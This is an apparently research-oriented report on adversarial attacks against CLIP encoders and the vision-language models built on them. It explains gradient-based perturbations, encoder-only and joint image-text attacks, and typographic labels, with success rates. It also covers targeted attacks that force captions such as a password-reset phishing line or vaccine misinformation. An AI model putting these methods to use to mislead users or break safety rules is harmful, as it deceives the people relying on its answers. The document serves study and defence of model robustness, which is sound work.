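# Adversarial robustness of CLIP-based vision-language models: how attacks and defences carry from the image encoder to the models built on it

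## What is being attacked, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misinterprets it. A model's adversarial robustness is its resistance to such images. Vision-language models take an image and a prompt and answer in text. Many of them process the image with CLIP, a system for comparing images with sentences that OpenAI published in 2021, so a weakness in CLIP can also affect the models built on it.

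OpenFlamingo, an open-source vision-language model, correctly captioned a photograph of horses in a field as a herd of horses grazing. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, then changed the colour values of the pixels, each by at most 1/255 of the full range, and the caption became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest change that such a file can hold. A person would see the same photograph. The attack was designed only to push the model away from the correct caption, not towards any particular wrong one.

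The prompt and the model's weights stayed the same. Images reach OpenFlamingo's language model only through CLIP's image encoder, so an explanation of the failure has to start with that encoder.

### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. They first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. Training it to predict only which text belongs to which image took much less compute.

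Training works on batches of N image-text pairs. For every one of the N × N combinations, the procedure computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss falls as the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false pairs less so. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

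The first term measures how well the model matches each image to its text, and the second measures how well it matches each text to its image. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns during training, sets how much small differences in similarity count. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to learn to score each image's own text above the 32,767 others in the batch. Researchers call this contrastive training.

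A classifier comes out of it almost for free. To sort pictures into classes that CLIP never trained on as classes, one writes a sentence for each, such as "a photo of a horse", embeds the sentences and the picture, and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and $t_k$ is the sentence for class k. This method is called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

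Suppose there are three classes, with similarities invented for the purpose:

| Sentence | Original image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a horse | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| a photo of a giraffe | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| a photo of a dog | 0.19 | 0.18 |

CLIP labels the original image "horse". If it multiplies similarities by 100, the highest factor its training allowed, before turning them into probabilities, "horse" gets 99.7%. In the perturbed image, two of the similarities have changed by 0.04 and 0.05, and "giraffe" gets about 95% with the same factor. CLIP chooses the sentence on the list with the highest similarity, even if it is a poor match, so an attacker who wants a wrong label only has to make a wrong sentence score highest.

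### From the encoder to a sentence

The version of CLIP that matters most here, ViT-L/14, divides the image into squares 14 pixels wide and computes a vector for each (the patch tokens), plus one summary vector for the whole image (the CLS token). Zero-shot classification uses only the summary vector and picks the label with the highest similarity to it. A vision-language model generates text, so it needs more from the image than one vector.

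LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, shows in its simplest form how the encoder's output reaches a language model. The encoder produces the patch tokens, and a projector, a single matrix in the first version, converts each one into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. These vectors join the words of the prompt in the input sequence, and the language model, Vicuna, writes its answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, the version used in most of the experiments, has a CLIP encoder with a resolution of 336 × 336 pixels and a two-layer projector, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). Patches of 14 × 14 pixels make a 24 × 24 grid, so Vicuna receives 576 vectors that represent the image.

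Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They never updated the encoder, so the CLIP inside LLaVA has the same weights as the CLIP that anybody can download, which helps both attackers and defenders.

OpenFlamingo leaves the word sequence unchanged and adds cross-attention layers to the language model. In these layers, the text supplies the queries and the image features supply the keys and values, so every position in the text can draw a weighted mixture of image features. The encoder is again a frozen ViT-L/14, but the language model is MPT-7B. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share an encoder and little else, so researchers often test them side by side. Both use all of CLIP's tokens, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust CLIP*, and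 LLaVA takes them from the second-last layer. A CLIP classifier and a LLaVA model therefore use different outputs of the same network, and protecting one output does not automatically protect the other.

Many newer models don't use the original CLIP. Some use SigLIP, an encoder trained on image-text pairs with a different loss, and the InternVL models use their own encoder, InternViT. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe two further departures in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. Kimi K3's developers trained its encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model, while recent models from Google's Gemma team and from Thinking Machines Lab have no separate encoder and feed patches of pixels straight into the language model. In the paper's controlled comparison, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute. If developers act on that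 result, fewer models will contain an image encoder with public weights. Most of the evidence on robustness, though, comes from LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

### Who attacks, and what the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what the attacker may change. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change permitted to any pixel value. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, so every pixel value may change by up to ε at once. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes of 2/255 to be completely imperceptible, and think that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. By that standard, the harder tests that use 8/255 are closer to stress tests than to simulations of a stealthy attack.

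An attacker needs to hide the perturbation only when there is someone to deceive. Schlarmann and Hein considered an honest user and a malicious third party. The third party posts a doctored picture on the web, the user asks an assistant about it, and the assistant replies with false information or a link to a fraudulent site. The user has some reason to believe the reply because the assistant is usually right about ordinary pictures, but a visible disturbance in the image would give the attack away. A user who wants to break the model's own safety rules (a jailbreak) can perturb the image as heavily as they like. Studies of that case have allowed 16/255 or more, or set no limit at all. A success rate for jailbreaks at 16/255 and one for stealthy misinformation at 2/255 therefore measure different things, even on the same model.

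Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they have the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, which is realistic for any openly released model. In a black-box attack they cannot compute these gradients. In the strictest version, which *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adopts, they cannot even query the victim model. They compute the perturbation on a public model such as CLIP, called the surrogate, and submit the finished image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses "black-box" differently, for an attacker who has the weights and gradients and lacks only the knowledge of what the user does to the image before the model processes it. Most others would call that attacker white-box.

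Then there is the aim. The giraffe came from an untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks a particular one, for example the sentence "Please reset your password". In symbols, the untargeted attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes the correct caption y as improbable as possible,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{l}\log p\,(y_l\mid y_{<l},\,x+\delta)$$

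where $y_l$ is the l-th token of the caption and the prompt is left out for brevity. The targeted attacker puts the desired sentence in place of y and minimises the same sum. Both of these run through the entire model. An attack can also stop at the encoder and simply push the embedding of x + δ as far as possible from the embedding of x. That costs far less computing time and does not require the language model at all.

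### Scoring the damage

The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with human captions of the same image, giving more weight to rarer ones. Scores start at 0 and have no fixed maximum. Good models exceed 100 on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

Schlarmann and Hein took 1,000 human captions from COCO and shuffled them at random among the images, 100 times over. The average score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81, so a model that scores about 3 on COCO does no better than human captions assigned to random images. This baseline applies only to COCO, because the scale differs on other datasets. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, the same unattacked LLaVA model scored 115.5 on COCO and 77.5 on Flickr30k.

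CIDEr measures how much of the correct caption is lost, not what replaced it. It therefore gives low scores both to the giraffe sentence, which is fluent and believable, and to the output of another attack in the same study, at 4/255, which repeated the words "spider web" over and over. Only the giraffe sentence is dangerous, because no user would take the repeated words seriously.

The common question-answering datasets hold ten human answers to each question. A model's answer usually gets full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial credit if only one or two did. Some papers average this accuracy with CIDEr across datasets to get one figure. That figure has no unit, and the CIDEr scores dominate it because they are larger.

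Targeted attacks are measured by attack success rate, the share of attacked images that meet some criterion of success. Schlarmann and Hein count a success only when the exact target sentence appears in the output, so an output that gives the same false message in other words would count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful when the output differs from the correct label, which can be too loose a criterion. It works for one-word answers, but two correct captions of the same photograph rarely match word for word, so researchers have to decide how much a caption must differ to count as wrong. Studies decide this differently, so a success rate of 60% in one can be a weaker result than 40% in another.

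### Computing the perturbation

Nearly all of these attacks descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each colour value the direction in which a small change makes matters worse for the model. He moves every value one small step in that direction, cuts back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

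$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_t))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a colour value of 100 can rise to 104 in four steps, and a fifth step to 105 is cut back to 104. For a targeted attack, the sign before α is a minus because the attacker wants the loss to fall.

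The result depends on the step size α, and a poor choice makes the attack look weaker than it is. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adjusts the step size automatically and leaves only the number of iterations to choose. When Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks on LLaVA at 2/255, the attacks succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 iterations and in all cases with 10,000. Stopping at 500 would therefore have overestimated the model's robustness.

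The same group built a staged attack to get more strength out of limited computing time. Malik and colleagues call it APGD-Ensemble, although it does not combine several surrogate models. For captioning, the procedure runs APGD against each of a COCO image's five human captions in turn, for 100 iterations each, at half precision for speed. It drops an image as soon as its CIDEr score falls below 10, since the attack has already succeeded. It then runs a slower, stronger attack at single precision on the remaining images, starting from the most damaging perturbation found so far for each. For question answering, the procedure uses the five most frequent human answers and adds targeted attacks that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word", presumably because these are almost never right.

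The choice of attack can change a result more than the choice of model does. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on COCO with an adversarially trained version of CLIP, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under a single run of APGD against one human caption, it scored 48.6 CIDEr, which suggests a degraded but working system. Under APGD-Ensemble, the same model at the same budget scored 17.9. Any measured robustness is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it.

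### Two kinds of transfer

Almost all of this report concerns whether attacks and defences applied to an encoder carry over to a larger model built on it. An attacker needs a perturbation computed on one public encoder to mislead a model whose internals he has never seen. Zhang and colleagues point out that the perturbation must first disturb the victim model's own encoder, which may have a different patch size and different training data. The disturbance must then pass through the projector and the language model and change the answer.

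For the defender, the question is whether a CLIP encoder made resistant by adversarial training, which means training it on perturbed images, stays resistant when it replaces the original encoder in a finished LLaVA. It may not, because the projector and the language model learnt to work with the old embeddings, and an attacker with white-box access can target the whole system, including the parts that nobody hardened.

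## Why do small changes to an image fool a CLIP encoder?

Changing one pixel value by 4/255 has practically no effect on CLIP. But the standard input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. An attack changes all of them at once, raising or lowering each one so that the small effects add up.

### A toy score

Take a model much simpler than CLIP, with invented weights. It computes a single score, positive for "giraffe" and negative for "horse", by multiplying each colour value $x_i$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results:

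$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} w_i x_i$$

Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, so no single value matters much. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight by 4/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All 150,528 contributions then push the score upwards, and it rises by

$$150{,}528\times 0.001\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx 2.36$$

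Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. About half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of values, and its typical size is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.001\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx 0.006$$

The coordinated change moves the score about 388 times as far as a random change typically does, although no pixel value moves any further. Suppose a photograph of a horse scores −1. The attacker needs to raise the score by just over 1, and a budget of 2/255 raises it by 1.18. Random changes would typically fail even if each spanned the whole range from black to white, because they would move the score by only about 0.39.

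People can't reliably judge how a perturbation will affect a model by looking at it, because a coordinated pattern and a random one look like the same faint grain.

### What a deep encoder adds

CLIP's image encoder is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes it behaves much like one. If g is the gradient of the similarity between an image and a text with respect to the pixel values, then

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t)\big)\approx\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t)\big)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

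and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The best small change again follows the sign of each $g_i$, as a step of PGD does. The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point, which is why PGD needs many steps. The figure of 2.36 has no counterpart in CLIP, since a cosine similarity never exceeds 1, but a shift of a few hundredths can be enough, as with the horse and the giraffe.

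CLIP encoders are also more sensitive to coordinated changes than to random ones. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacked images with noisy ones, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Random noise at 4/255 left the embeddings about as stable as those of clean images, but even attacks at 1/255 made them behave quite differently.

The toy score also responds equally to every pattern of changes whose signs match the weights, whereas a real encoder is far more sensitive to some patterns than to others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry shapes and shading to fine ones that carry texture and edges. Nie and colleagues restricted the attacker to one band of these patterns at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. Broad patterns moved it little, especially at budgets below 4/255, while medium and fine ones moved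 it a long way. An attacker limited to broad patterns needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns did at 2/255, and at that budget the waves were plainly visible.

The researchers found matching evidence by blurring images. As they filtered out more fine detail, the embedding of a clean image changed gradually, while that of an attacked image changed abruptly, so the attack must depend on the detail that the filter removed.

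Their explanation is that CLIP gives much weight to fine patterns that help to tell classes apart but mean little to a human viewer. The measurements are stronger evidence for the sensitivity than for this explanation of it. CLIP is also vulnerable to changes that don't rely on fine detail. When the same group let an attacker adjust the colours of the whole picture with smooth curves, without any limit per pixel, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.9% to 2.2%, and the attack still worked after blurring. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels in one corner, about 2% of the picture, reduced accuracy to zero. The toy score can account for the patch, because moving 3,072 values by half the range each shifts the score by about 1.5. It does not explain why smooth changes of colour work so well.

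The linear picture is also only partly right about how the best perturbation depends on the image. In a weighted sum, the best perturbation is the same for every image because the weights are fixed. CLIP's gradient varies from image to image, but only partly. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on random noise and on the average of all the images in a dataset, then added them to real photographs. The perturbations still worked against the CLIP model used to compute them. Part of the attack direction therefore depends on the encoder rather than the image, which is also why universal perturbations, single patterns that work on many images, are possible.

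### What the attacker optimises

An attacker who knows the task can aim at the correct answer. For zero-shot classification, that means making the sentence for the true class y lose to the others:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

The attacker gains by moving the image away from the correct sentence, which lowers the numerator, and by moving it towards any wrong one, which raises the denominator. The attacker needs the image's label and the full list of classes.

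Neither is necessary if he attacks the embedding itself. He can push it away from its clean value,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|_2^2$$

or pull it towards a vector v of his choice, which may be the embedding of another image x′ or of a text t′:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),v\big),\qquad v=\phi(x')\ \text{ or }\ v=\psi(t')$$

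In the pushing attack, the attacker has to start from a small random perturbation, because the distance is at its minimum at δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero.

Both formulas use only the encoders, the image and, for the pulling attack, a target, so the attacker needs no class list, question or language model. Any system that later uses the embedding, whether a classifier, a search engine or LLaVA, receives the altered version. The attacker must choose whether φ stands for the summary vector or the patch tokens, because a perturbation that moves one may not move the other as far.

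Distance in the embedding space limits what any attack can achieve. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality about an original and a retrained encoder that holds for any two image embeddings u and v and any text t:

$$\big|\cos(u,\psi(t))-\cos(v,\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2,\|v\|_2)}$$

If the perturbed embedding stays close to the clean one, its cosine similarity to any sentence can't change much. But doubling an embedding's length moves it a long way without changing any of its cosine similarities. A large distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings is therefore necessary for a successful attack on a CLIP classifier, but not sufficient.

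Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured what the different objectives do to the same 10,000 ImageNet images. They attacked each image with PGD, changing only the objective, and recorded how similar the result was to the clean image, to the sentence for its class and to a detailed caption. (For the training runs in the same paper they used a budget of 4/255.)

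| Objective of the attack | Similarity to clean image | Similarity to class sentence | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Away from the class sentence | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Away from the caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Away from the clean embedding | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |

The attack on the embedding used no text, but it still cut the image's similarity to the class sentence by 40% and to the caption by half. An attack against one text reduces the similarity to that text more. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the attack on class sentences leaves the rest of the image's meaning mostly intact. That seems too strong, since this attack also cut the similarity to the caption by a third.

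An ordinary photograph has a similarity of only about 0.3 with a text that describes it correctly (top row of the table). If a pulling attack raised an image's similarity with a false text to 0.4, the image would match that text better than real photographs usually match their own descriptions.

Bagdasaryan, Jha and colleagues developed this idea in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, which first appeared in 2023. They attacked systems such as ImageBind, which places images, sounds and texts in one shared space, by altering an image or a sound so that its embedding lay close to that of a chosen input of another kind, such as a text. The altered inputs then misled image generators, text generators and classifiers that the attack had not used. Later measurements support the central claim that an attack on the embedding needs no knowledge of the task, since attacks were hardly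 weaker without the correct label. On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.0% both under attacks on the correct sentence and under attacks towards a chosen wrong class. Attacks that used no label reduced it to 0.1%, and a stronger attack brought that down to 0.0% as well.

### How much accuracy is left

An attacker with access to the weights can defeat CLIP almost completely with a budget of 1/255. Nie and colleagues tested the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 datasets, ranging from everyday objects to satellite pictures and tissue samples. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% on clean images to about 1% after ten steps of PGD at 1/255. With 50 steps at 4/255, the average was 0.0% in every group of datasets.

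The larger ViT-L/14, the type of encoder inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, did better on clean images but not under attack. At 1/255, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 4.0% on general objects and from 84.2% to 0.3% on fine-grained classes, such as pet breeds and car models.

In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) got much the same result with a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, again with ten steps at 1/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 85.12% to 0.74%. The attacked model does worse than the 10% expected from random guessing because the perturbation steers it away from the correct class specifically, so the result doesn't mean the embedding has lost all information about the picture.

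These results are for an undefended encoder against an attacker with full access. They measure how easily attackers can mislead CLIP by changing only the image, the one input they can change in classification.

### Changing the image and the text together

Image-text retrieval offers a second input to attack. A retrieval system ranks texts by their similarity to an image, or images by their similarity to a text, and an attacker who controls both can separate a matching pair from two sides:

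$$\min_{\delta,\,t'}\ \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t')\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad d(t,t')\le k$$

Here d counts the words that differ between the original text t and the altered text t′, and k is usually 1.

If an attacker changes the image and the text independently, the two changes may partly cancel. If the new word moves the text's embedding in the same direction as the perturbation moves the image's, the two embeddings remain close together. Co-Attack (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) addresses this by altering the text first, then computing the image perturbation against the altered text so that the two embeddings move apart.

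A year later, Lu, Wang and colleagues published the Set-level Guidance Attack. An image in a retrieval dataset usually has several captions, and a perturbation computed against only one can leave the image close enough to the others for the system to find it. Their attack uses all the captions together, along with copies of the image at several sizes. They also meant the wider set of pairs to make the perturbation less dependent on the model used to compute it.

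Recent attacks keep this scheme and refine the steps. Yu and colleagues hide each word of the caption in turn to find the position where a change does the most harm. They then alternate between updating the image and choosing a replacement for that one word, so each step uses the latest version of the other input. They argue that earlier attacks of this kind still depend on the peculiarities of the model used to compute them, and work less well on models that combine image and text differently.

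The importance of joint attacks depends on whether the attacker controls the text as well as the image. A seller can alter both the photograph and the description in a product listing. Someone who posts a doctored picture for others to show to an assistant cannot control the questions they ask, so an attacker targeting a vision-language model can usually alter only the image. Hardening the image encoder is not enough to protect a retrieval system from joint attacks, because a substituted word still reaches the text encoder unchanged.

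### Words written on an object

Handwritten text in an image can also fool CLIP. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. When they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

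A typographic attack, which adds a written word to the image, also fools CLIP, but it has little else in common with the perturbations above. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or surrogate model. The change is large, visible and confined to a small part of the picture, so a budget such as 4/255 doesn't describe it. CLIP recognises the word correctly but gives it too much weight compared with the object. Contrastive training encourages this, because a word in a web image is often a good clue to the accompanying text.

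Measuring the effect of a misleading word requires images of the same scene with and without it. For the dataset in *SCAM* (2025), nine contributors put handwritten labels on real objects and photographed them with their phones. The dataset also includes the same scenes without the misleading word and with the text inserted digitally. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, cites an average fall in accuracy of 26% across the 99 models that *SCAM* tested. This is much smaller than the fall under white-box perturbations, but the attack needs only a handwritten word and works on physical objects.

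*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenCLIP encoders of different sizes, all trained on a public dataset of two billion image-text pairs. Their average accuracy was between 45.6% and 57.7% on four collections of images with misleading words. They scored 81.5% on clean images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. Those are mostly different pictures, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the words lowered accuracy.

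Liu, Ye and colleagues also studied where in the network the words take effect. Each layer of the encoder contains several attention heads, which determine how much the summary vector takes from each patch. They split the output of every head in the last fifth of the layers into many features and looked at the images that activated each one. Some features responded to images that looked alike, such as pictures of mallards, while others responded to images that had only printed text in common. The text features were concentrated in particular heads.

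The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the patches to the summary vector in those heads alone. On one of the four collections, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point. Because they changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the selected heads transmit much of the word's influence. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of labelled objects, accuracy rose less, from 55.1% to 69.9%. Either other parts of the network also transmit the word's influence, or some of those photographs are hard to classify anyway. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) had used the same kind of intervention, but needed labelled images to find the heads.

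Not every encoder works this way. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on typographic attacks and other difficult images. Like Liu, Ye and colleagues, they found heads in CLIP that responded strongly to text. They found no such concentration in SigLIP2, the newer version of SigLIP and the most robust model overall. They suggest its training data may be the reason, but did not test this.

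In the same comparison, versions of CLIP adversarially trained against small perturbations scored 31.6% on RTA-100, below ordinary CLIP. Some of the gap may reflect a general loss of accuracy. In the 16-dataset test by Nie and colleagues, one such encoder averaged 50.1% on clean images, compared with 63.6% for the original. There was also little reason to expect this training to help, because perturbations of a few 255ths cannot form a legible word across an object. The training therefore includes no examples in which following the text leads to the wrong answer.

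## How does a fooled encoder change captions and answers?

In a vision-language model, a projector and a language model turn the perturbed embedding into text. The language model also receives the user's prompt, and could guess the right answer from it even when the embedding is misleading. The simplest test of this is a white-box attack, where the attacker has the same encoder as the victim.

### Two objectives and their cost

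Let z(x) be the patch tokens that the encoder computes from image x, P the projector and q the prompt. In these symbols, an untargeted attack through the whole model (an end-to-end attack) solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p\big(y\mid P(z(x+\delta)),\,q\big)$$

where y is the correct text. An encoder-only attack makes the patch tokens point in a different direction from the clean ones:

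$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(z(x+\delta),\,z(x)\big)$$

The second formula contains neither y nor q, so the attacker can use the same perturbed image whatever the user asks. Researchers often call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows one part of the victim model but not the rest.

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated that attacking the full COCO test through the whole 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model would take 25.5 hours with APGD and 41.9 hours with the staged APGD-Ensemble. Their encoder-only attack took 8.5 hours with 100 steps at 4/255, about a fifth of the estimated time for the staged attack. They claim an eightfold speedup over the staged attack, but that figure comes from a run with 50 steps at 8/255.

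The same group also tried extending the attack to disturb the language model's internal states. On COCO, the extended attack took 3 hours 11 minutes instead of 52 minutes and did no more damage. LLaVA scored 7.3 CIDEr, compared with 7.1 under the encoder-only version. An attacker who only wants a wrong caption therefore gains almost nothing by also attacking the language model.

### Attacking through the whole model

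The 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein, the source of the giraffe caption, is still the baseline for end-to-end attacks. They ran 500 iterations of APGD against OpenFlamingo on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets test captions, and the other two, OK-VQA and VizWiz, test answers. OK-VQA has questions that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

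| Dataset and measure | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA (accuracy, %) | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz (accuracy, %) | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

An attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered the model's COCO score by 89% and its OK-VQA score by 94%. At 4/255, its COCO captions scored below 3.01, the score for randomly assigned human captions. The captions often remained fluent. At 1/255, the model captioned a photograph of a graffiti-covered public toilet "Two men cleaning an underwater oil spill."

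OpenFlamingo can also take example images with their captions in the prompt. Four such examples raised its clean COCO score to 94.56 but gave almost no protection against attack. At 1/255 the score fell to 11.30, even though the attacker altered only the image to be described.

OpenFlamingo is an old model, but in 2026 Malik and colleagues still found severe vulnerability in models built on ordinary CLIP, at the larger perturbation budget of 8/255.

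An end-to-end attack can also make the model output text the attacker chose. Schlarmann and Hein tried to make OpenFlamingo caption COCO images with the exact words "Please reset your password". Without example images in the prompt, they succeeded in 51.66% of cases at 1/255 and in all cases at 4/255. A longer sentence, which claimed that a person had suffered severe side effects after vaccination, appeared in only 4.00% of cases at 1/255 and 83.80% at 4/255.

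The first sentence has four words and the second has eight. If every word were equally hard to force and the words were independent, the success rate for the second sentence would be the square of the rate for the first, or about 27%. The measured rate is only 4%. Some words may be harder to force than others, but the words are also not independent, because a single small perturbation has to produce all of them, and a change that helps produce one word may make another harder to produce.

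This also explains why targeted attacks need so many iterations. In a separate test on 100 COCO images at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of APGD iterations. Ten iterations of an untargeted attack cut the CIDEr score to 38.57, but no targeted attack succeeded in ten iterations. Targeted success was 12% after 100 iterations, 56% after 500, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 5,000.

An untargeted attack does some harm as soon as any important word of the caption changes, but a targeted attack succeeds only when the whole target sentence appears. A targeted attack can therefore make steady progress for hundreds of iterations without succeeding. In a hypothetical example, if each of four target words independently comes out correctly in 60% of cases, the full sentence appears in only 13%. If more iterations raise the rate for each word to 95%, the sentence appears in 81%. Measured rates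 rise in a similar way. A larger perturbation budget can reduce the number of iterations needed. At 4/255, 500 iterations were enough to produce the password sentence on every image.

### Attacking the encoder alone

An encoder-only attacker has to decide which output of the encoder to disturb, and how. VT-Attack, which Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Break the Visual Perception*, combines three aims:

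- It pushes each patch token away from its clean value.
- It sorts the clean tokens into groups, which tend to correspond to objects or regions, and pushes each token away from the centre of its group. Without this, a token could move some distance and still resemble the others from the same object.
- It lowers the similarity between the CLS token and the image's caption, for which it needs the caption and CLIP's text encoder.

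Mei and colleagues' VEAttack targets only the patch tokens and uses no text. They reason that LLaVA's language model receives the patch tokens, so an attack on the CLS token affects it only through a side effect on those tokens. They estimate that in a single attention layer where the CLS token draws about equally on all n patches, disturbing the CLS token disturbs the patch tokens by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much. This limit is roughly a fifth with 256 patches and an eighth with the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5.

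The experiment is better evidence than the estimate, which assumes equal attention. That assumption is doubtful because some of CLIP's attention heads respond mainly to printed text. At 2/255, LLaVA's COCO score fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when the attack targeted the CLS token, to 22.0 when it targeted both kinds of token, and to 10.8 when it targeted only the patch tokens. Including the CLS token weakened the attack, presumably because part of the perturbation went into changing that token, which the language model doesn't receive.

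The choice of distance measure matters almost as much as the choice of token. When Mei and colleagues maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed patch tokens instead of reducing their cosine similarity, LLaVA still scored 46.9 on COCO at 2/255. They suggest that the Euclidean attack can concentrate its changes in a few dimensions to which the projector is insensitive. On one of the question-answering datasets, VQAv2, however, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence did more damage than using cosine similarity at 4/255.

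Could the projector filter the disturbance out? For a projector that is a single matrix W, Mei and colleagues prove that it cannot, as long as the smallest singular value of W is above zero:

$$\|\Delta z\,W\|_F\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|_F$$

Here Δz is the change in the patch tokens, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5, so at least about 60% of the change would get through the projector. But the proof is for a single matrix, and LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers, so the proof doesn't directly apply. The inequality also covers only the language model's input, and the model could in principle give the same answer even when that input changes.

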